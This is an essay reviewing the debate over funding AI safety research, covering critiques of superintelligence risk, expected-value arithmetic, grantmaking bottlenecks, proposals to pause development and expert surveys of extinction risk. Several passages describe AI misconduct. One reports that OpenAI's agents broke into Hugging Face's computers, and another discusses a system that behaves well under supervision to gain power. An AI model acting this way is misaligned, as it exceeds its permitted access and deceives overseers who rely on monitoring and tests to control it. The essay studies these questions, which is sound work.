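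Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, their first use, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Forecasts of superintelligence concentrate on invention, while most of the effects on society come with the reorganisation. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to make a clear difference to productivity statistics, partly because factories had to change their layouts and habits. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

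They expect the same caution to protect people from a misaligned AI. An AI that took instructions in a disastrously literal way would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. A system might behave well only until it gained power, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem. They would also rely on controls that work even if the AI's goals are wrong, such as audits, monitoring, access limits, and automatic shut-offs like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges.

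Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argued in *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without them only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and construction. Each step towards such an economy would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

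These arguments assume that society would have to adopt a dangerous system before it could do harm. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost at once, and an intelligence explosion would start there. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face's computers without Hugging Face having to adopt them. Checkpoints help only if people stop at them, and a firm will usually make money by automating the next stage of production. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply on deception is weakest for the most worrying case, a system that behaves well under supervision in order to gain power, because such a system would pass the small tests that are supposed to expose it.

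The two sides have moved closer. Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team published a list of shared views in *Asterisk* magazine. AI 2027 is a scenario in which superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Both groups agreed that AI alignment is unsolved and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about whether it will arrive soon.

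The normal-technology view also does not imply that safety research gets too much money. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend funding research on AI risks, but complain that this research concentrates on what models can do and neglects questions such as how criminals actually use them. Narayanan made a similar argument in his reply to the 2023 statement on extinction, written with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. According to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they argued that the danger comes from the people who control AI and that the best protection is a strong research community working on better-understood risks. On this view, the field may be both too small and focused on the wrong problems.

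### The arithmetic of future lives

Thorstad's objection applies to all existential risks. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues that writers such as Bostrom greatly overstate the value of reducing them. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives amount to 10 million centuries with a billion lives in each. We can count all those lives as saved only if we assume that humanity will also survive the dangers of later centuries.

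Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity gets through this century, the expected number of centuries, including this one, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If existential risk stays at 10% per century, humanity's expected future is 10 centuries, or 10 billion lives. Reducing the risk by 10^-8, which Bostrom valued at 100 million lives, then saves an expected 100 lives. The table shows how this number changes with the risk in later centuries.

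| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | About 1 million | About 10 million |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

Removing this century's risk completely would be worth r × 1/r, or exactly one century of human life, whether the risk in every century (r) is 1% or 50%. Anyone who thinks humanity lives under a high and lasting risk should therefore put a fairly modest value on getting through the next hundred years.

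Thorstad identifies two related errors. The first is to treat small changes in humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years as easy to make. For that chance to be even 10^-8, the average risk per century would have to be below about one in 540,000. The second is to assume that future populations will be as large as the Earth can support, although birth rates are falling in much of the world.

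Defenders of the large numbers usually reply that the present is a "time of perils": the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives. A well-aligned superintelligence might bring this about by protecting people from later dangers, including other AI systems. But as the table shows, the later risk would have to be extremely low for the large numbers to hold. A fall from 10% to 1% per century multiplies the benefit by only ten. The reply also relies on AI becoming powerful enough to secure the future for millions of years, which is a much stronger claim than that AI could cause a disaster.

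Thorstad's criticism seriously weakens Bostrom's calculation, but it does much less to weaken the argument for studying AI risk. If research lowered the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the people now alive, without counting anyone in the future. The argument therefore depends on whether research can lower the risk that much. Richards and colleagues compare the case for making AI extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The comparison is a good objection to arguments that depend on vanishingly small probabilities. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the dispute is about whether those claims are right.

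### Attention and interests

Many critics think talk of extinction does harm even if the danger is real. Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and funders have limited time and money, so making extinction a global priority would take resources from work on surveillance, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers. It could also distort regulation. Limits on the public release of AI models might make sense against a rogue AI but make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems, to be useful immediately.

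Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, ask whether the academic literature makes extinction plausible enough to deserve policymakers' attention. In September 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 items on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria, they had 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one, looking for undefended assumptions.

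Many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed compared machines with people, and a considerable proportion brought in consciousness or sentience, often moving from present-day AI to superintelligence without explaining how one would lead to the other. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common, and the reviewers thought these made guesses look more precise than they were. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that any future AI would depend on. One exception was a paper in which Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, citing the physical limits on hardware and the falling productivity of research. Bareis and colleagues conclude that AI extinction scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to futures that policymakers should put first.

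The reviewers' criticism of the missing economics is fair, and it bears directly on how fast AI could improve itself. Their complaint about consciousness matters less, because the main argument for danger doesn't depend on consciousness. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that the risk did not require "spontaneous malevolent consciousness", only a powerful system with badly specified objectives. The review's databases also left out most books, blogs and institute reports, where much of the debate takes place, and the reviewers acknowledge that their method misses some scientific views. A survey can show that a literature is poor without refuting the best argument in it. If peer-reviewed work on the subject is this thin, that could equally be a reason to fund better work.

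Other critics suspect the motives of the people giving the warnings. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Price, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The charge returned in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, since most of its predictions have been wrong.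 In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks the constant focus on extinction has made AI's existing harms worse. Some critics also point to the money behind existential-risk groups.

Firms do have something to gain from the warnings. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies hype fear to get rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them, and they can afford expensive safety tests more easily than start-ups can. But the sceptics disagree about whether the warnings are good for business. LeCun told Forlini that they are the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Coxon attacked his former employer, and Constantin reports that the wave of posts after his resignation looked like imitation rather than a coordinated campaign. A company may also exaggerate a danger that is real. X and Sharma (2026) allow in *The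 men building AI want us to fear it* that AI leaders may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Suspicion of companies is a good reason to fund research that they don't control.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten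 years, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment asked for all three ratings.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms. That result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (P = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such effect. There, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever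 headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of heavy news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines before answering. The experiments also measured public concern, whereas Richards and colleagues worry mainly about money, laws and researchers' time. A foundation can't spend the same dollar on two problems, even if people can care about both. Price recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together to avoid wasteful specialisation, and some methods may serve both. Researchers would have to follow grants and careers over several years, and estimate where the money and people would otherwise have gone, to find out whether existential-risk research has displaced other work.

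## The view that research money is no longer the main shortage

Some people who accept that superintelligence could end civilisation still wouldn't put the next dollar into research. Some think the field has too few people to spend it well. Others think companies will ignore the findings, or that the research can't finish in time unless somebody slows AI development. If any of them is right, the field could be very small for its stakes and still gain little from a larger budget.

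### Too few people to spend it

A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can spend before quality falls sharply. Large fortunes are now heading towards philanthropy, as the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in shares and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A May 2026 essay on the blog The Counterfactual considered how AI safety should use this money and argued that research can't absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. According to the essay, the field also has only roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers, the people who find and check projects for funders, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with three investigators.

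Both figures come from posts that encouraged people to become grantmakers. The first is from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), which Julian Hazell wrote a few weeks after leaving a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving. A footnote describes that figure as a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes, and gives 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs are included. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists 70 full-time equivalent staff at Coefficient Giving alone and nearly 40 more at ten other funders. Many of them probably don't investigate grants, so the two counts may be compatible, but "30 to 60" is a rough guess.

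The $140 million figure comes from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025). Before the year ended, Jake Mendel, who works on the technical team, forecast that its grants would total "over $140 million", up from $40 million in 2024. That is about $47 million for each of the three investigators. The team's headcount had tripled in a year and its grants had roughly tripled, yet Mendel thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic and the limit were a shortage of good projects, the extra money should have done less good per dollar. Mendel's impression suggests instead that good projects had gone unfunded because the team had too few people to review them, though this is a grantmaker's opinion of the team's own grants, in a job advertisement.

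Colleagues describe the same backlog. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient Giving wrote in a May 2026 hiring notice, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new recruit would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the organisation hires one person fewer, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

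One commenter, who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to reconcile with what grantees were saying, and named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several possible explanations. A group might want money from other funders, might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or might be waiting its turn for a review. It might also do good with the money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

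Whether the field "cannot absorb" more money depends on the standard a funder sets. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* explains that Coefficient Giving wants each dollar it spends to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving that dollar to someone with a $50,000 salary. A donor with a lower standard could spend much more right away. Any single figure for how much the field can absorb therefore assumes some minimum quality.

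A shortage of grantmakers is also easier to fix than a shortage of projects, because extra grantmakers can clear a backlog of proposals within months but can't turn a student into a research leader that quickly. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, its grantmaker Peter Favaloro wrote that a lack of staff had limited its technical grants, but also that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Muehlhauser acknowledged in his 2026 post that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications, so the staff were increasingly looking for founders and helping them start new groups, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

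Funders could hire less selectively or let more people give out the money. Mendel expected to lower the hiring bar slightly but worried about the long-term damage from lowering it a lot. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) suspects that the field may be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". That year the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, let many individuals give out its money on their own judgement. Young asks which of those grants did harm.

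### Funding tied to AI companies

The Future Fund collapsed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and AI safety now depends heavily on new fortunes made in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects these fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37–100 billion a year. Both figures cover giving to every cause, and nobody knows what share AI safety would get.

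Anthropic went public that autumn, which brought the money closer, but share prices can fall. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October and published them in November with comments from about five people who know the field. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher.

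Chen also suspects that two of the field's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are already heavily invested in AI. A donor with 80% of a fortune in AI shares would lose 64% of the fortune if those shares fell by 80%. Grantees that had hired staff expecting money from that fortune would have to lay many of them off.

Another of Chen's commenters thought this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if the crash happens because progress has stopped. But Chen suggests that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's model, in which case donors would lose their money while the danger remained. Even if progress did stall, researchers would finally have time for slow, careful work, and they would need salaries to do it.

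Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest, because if they funded a successful campaign to stop AI, they would lose money on their shares as well as spending it on grants. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, gets money from Coefficient Giving. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, goes further and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. The conflict doesn't prove that any funder has turned down a good project because of it, but it is a reason to have some funders, including governments, whose money doesn't come from AI.

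### Findings that companies can ignore

The Counterfactual essay also argues that even if research could absorb the money, without legislation every technical advance in safety would be "effectively optional" for the companies that would have to use it. It therefore proposes spending the first several billion dollars on films, advertising, election campaigns and lobbying, because people in those industries already know how to spend such sums.

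The essay's evidence is that most people favour AI rules, but not strongly enough to base their vote on them. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, against 84% for the cost of living. The essay also puts the AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at $105 million, compared with $310,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group.

"Optional" is too strong for some research. Companies want their products to follow instructions, so they will adopt a method that makes this more reliable whether or not a law requires it. The claim holds much better for precautions that slow a company down or lose it customers, such as delaying a release, because a competitor can skip them. Laws that require such precautions still depend on research. If a legislature requires companies to show that a model is safe before they release it, someone must first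 invent a test that a dangerous model would fail.

Muehlhauser has doubts about the emphasis on publicity. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credits most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes, and the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is only a small part of the work. This supports spending on policy more than it supports spending billions on films.

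The political balance has also shifted since May. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation but reported no new donations in its latest quarterly filing. By October, pro-safety groups had become major funders. Advocates who say research is no longer neglected now have to ask whether advocacy is still neglected.

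The essay still supports funding research. It proposes spending the remaining money on training grantmakers, on computing clusters for safety work and on hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year each. Hiring a thousand people at the top of that range would cost $1 billion a year, so research could absorb billions if enough of them were willing to move.

### Slowing or stopping development

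Others think the scarcest resource is time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest example, because it spent longer than almost anyone trying to solve the problem through research. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of AI. He came to think AI could be dangerous, and the institute turned to the mathematics of keeping AI systems friendly. In April 2020 it announced its largest grant until then, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy.

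In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse. It kept some technical research going, but had concluded that more research would not be enough at the speed AI was moving.

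The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, similarly called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. Scientists can't reach such a consensus without a great deal of research, so the ban couldn't end without that research.

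By 2026 some of the people building AI were proposing limits on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that rival companies could hold safety talks. Antitrust claims were a practical concern. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

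On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Brockman was also a founding donor to Leading the Future, which is a reason to want more than a voluntary promise. The scheme can't work until researchers can measure both a model's ability and the strength of its safeguards.

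Research and delay can make each other more valuable. Suppose making superintelligence safe takes 50 units of work, researchers complete 5 units a year, and superintelligence is four years away. They will have done 20 units when it arrives. Doubling the pace of research would raise that to 40, while a two-year delay would raise it to 30. Neither is enough alone, but together they allow six years of work at 10 units a year, for a total of 60. The delay adds 10 units of work at the original pace and 20 at the doubled pace.

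The two can also replace each other. If the job took only 35 units, doubling the pace would be enough without a pause. A pause may have other benefits, such as giving legislators time to act, but it would be a weak remedy if few people used it to study safety. The arithmetic also leaves out that researchers can experiment only on systems that exist, so they might learn less in the later years of a long pause than in the first. A pause that moved computing power from capability research to safety research would help more, and economists have modelled how to divide computing power between the two.

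A serious pause would give safety researchers more time, but it might also leave them with less money, because it would probably cut the value of AI companies and so the fortunes of the donors who pay for much of the research. Governments that negotiate a pause would be wise to set aside a research budget with it.

### Building the capacity

People who still want more research money can answer the claim that the field can't absorb it by pointing out that money can train the missing people. The best example is MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. Hazell quotes Berger's account of it. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project by some students, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety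 and security. It admits 4–7% of applicants, or roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for every hundred places. Many of those applicants may not be suited to the work, but there are clearly enough people who want to enter the field.

On this view, the shortage of mentors comes from earlier neglect. A researcher with ten years' experience of AI safety in 2026 had to start in 2016, when hardly anyone would pay for it. Even in 2017, 80,000 Hours estimates, donations to the field were only about $9 million. Holding back money now because there are too few mentors would create the same shortage in the 2030s.

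Grantmaking has grown faster than the three-investigator figure suggests. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes commitments to technical safety, security and training rising from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. Part of the method was to involve fewer people in each decision, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Grants have also become much larger, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Checking one grant of that size takes far less work than checking 160 grants of $1 million.

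Some grantees are growing quickly too. Kairos, which helps bring people into AI safety, received $50 million for two years. It doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six.

These examples show that funders can move more money, but not that the money buys good research. A large commitment may take years to spend, and fast decisions leave less time to notice a bad project. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its impact. This shortage has lasted for years despite generous funding. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel a job in 2024, it had no other candidate left to ask.

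The reply is therefore persuasive if there are ten years to act, but much less so if there are only two. MATS took about seven years to grow from a student project into a major source of safety researchers. If superintelligence is as close as some of its developers expect, a mentor who starts training now will be ready too late, unless a pause allows more time. Organisations could still spend some money immediately on computing power and on salaries high enough to attract researchers who already have the skills.

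## How likely and how severe experts judge the risk to be

Nobody can measure the chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity's future, so people ask those who seem most likely to know. Their answers range from well under 1% this century to more than 10% in the next ten years. Part of that range is real disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in who answered, which outcome they had in mind and how the question was worded.

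### What AI researchers answered

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave about a one in three chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

People now mostly quote a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. Each got one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. The broadest version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

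The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median also doesn't show how many respondents gave higher estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, depending on the question.

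The second version was only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10%, with a mean of 19.4%. These answers were higher than those to the first version, even though losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. The third version was about the next 100 years and had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, close to the version with no time limit. Either respondents expected any disaster to come within a century or they paid little attention to the time limit.

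Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Respondents to some questions had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher believes. If sceptics like Dietterich don't answer while worried researchers do, the published figures will be too high.

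AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the concern that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were offered payment, so people had reasons to reply other than worry. Few could have quit over the questions about extinction, because about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Most usefully, the median estimate of the risk was still 5% among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject didn't produce the result.

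These checks account better for worried people who were eager to reply than for sceptics who refused, but the effect of the refusals can be estimated. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that people's opinions might explain about 10% of the non-responses. If all of those people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, then these sceptics make up about 8.5% of everyone contacted, and the true median is the answer now at about the 45th percentile. AI Impacts reports that this answer is also 5%, so many more sceptics would have to have refused to change the headline figure.

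AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote about bad outcomes other than extinction, so extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. It also warns that individual predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

About 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research broadly as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including ordinary work on making systems easier to interpret. The result is good evidence that most published AI researchers in 2023 thought safety research was getting too little attention. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence in particular, and respondents didn't have to say what should get less money in return.

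### Newer surveys

Later surveys have mostly asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether the typical estimate has gone up. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, to find the sources of disagreement ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

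Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who find the subject silly may not bother to read about it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. But the 21% figure suggests that many AI experts had not encountered a central part of the case for danger by 2025, so those who were unconcerned had not always considered and rejected it.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports on the largest survey of AI researchers so far. More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?", though AI Impacts puts the response rate at only 4%. The centre found "a very different story" from the common picture of computer scientists fixated on extinction. Even with a perfect sample, this finding would not necessarily contradict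 AI Impacts' results, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of misinformation at 95% may well name misinformation as the bigger worry.

Small groups of specialists sound more alarmed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want that because of job losses or cyberattacks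 while thinking extinction very unlikely.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, shows how much estimates depend on who is asked. Before the event, audience members gave an average probability of 50.5% in answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' broadest one. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap between the results probably comes from who chose to attend.

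### The forecasting tournament

People who specialise in forecasting rather than AI give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers estimated the probability of various disasters by 2100. The table compares their median answers about AI with those from the AI Impacts survey.

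| Group | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI Impacts respondents | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
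| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% |

The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A world where billions of people lived under the permanent control of machines would count for AI Impacts but not for the tournament. This difference may explain why the tournament's AI experts gave 3% while AI Impacts' respondents gave 5%. It can't explain the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, who answered the same questions but differed by a factor of eight on extinction and nearly six on mass death.

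Even the superforecasters' figure is far from negligible. It is 38,000 times Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million, and with eight billion people alive it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

Discussion did not bring the experts and superforecasters together, although the organisers had hoped it would. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was supposed to produce good shared predictions.

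In a study published in 2024, the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. Their forecasts were much closer for the chance of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI might cause harm and how severe that harm might be.

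When informed people still differ more than a hundredfold after long discussion, at least one side must be badly mistaken, and averaging their estimates would not show which.

### Why nobody can check the numbers

Weather forecasters can test their 30% forecasts by checking whether, across hundreds of them, it rained about 30% of the time. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, and waiting would hardly help. If one forecaster gives a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 3%, they give survival a 99.62% and a 97% chance. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would therefore favour the first forecast over the second by a factor of only 1.03.

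When estimates can't be checked, they can depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the answers to an ordinary question. The examples may have corrected a habit of choosing numbers like 5% for anything that seems unlikely, or they may have anchored people to very small numbers.

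AI Impacts disputes the suggestion that most researchers who put the risk at 5% mean "practically never". It argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It also reports that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 2% risk from a 10% one.

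Individual estimates are even harder to compare because many experts give no time frame and they differ on what counts as "doom" (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).

### A record of underestimating progress

The superforecasters have done badly on forecasts of AI progress that can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with the scores that language models later reached on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, while the domain experts did better, at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

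All three scores rose because language models improved faster than expected, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole outcome about 17 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, including those on other subjects.

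Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted a score of 32% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

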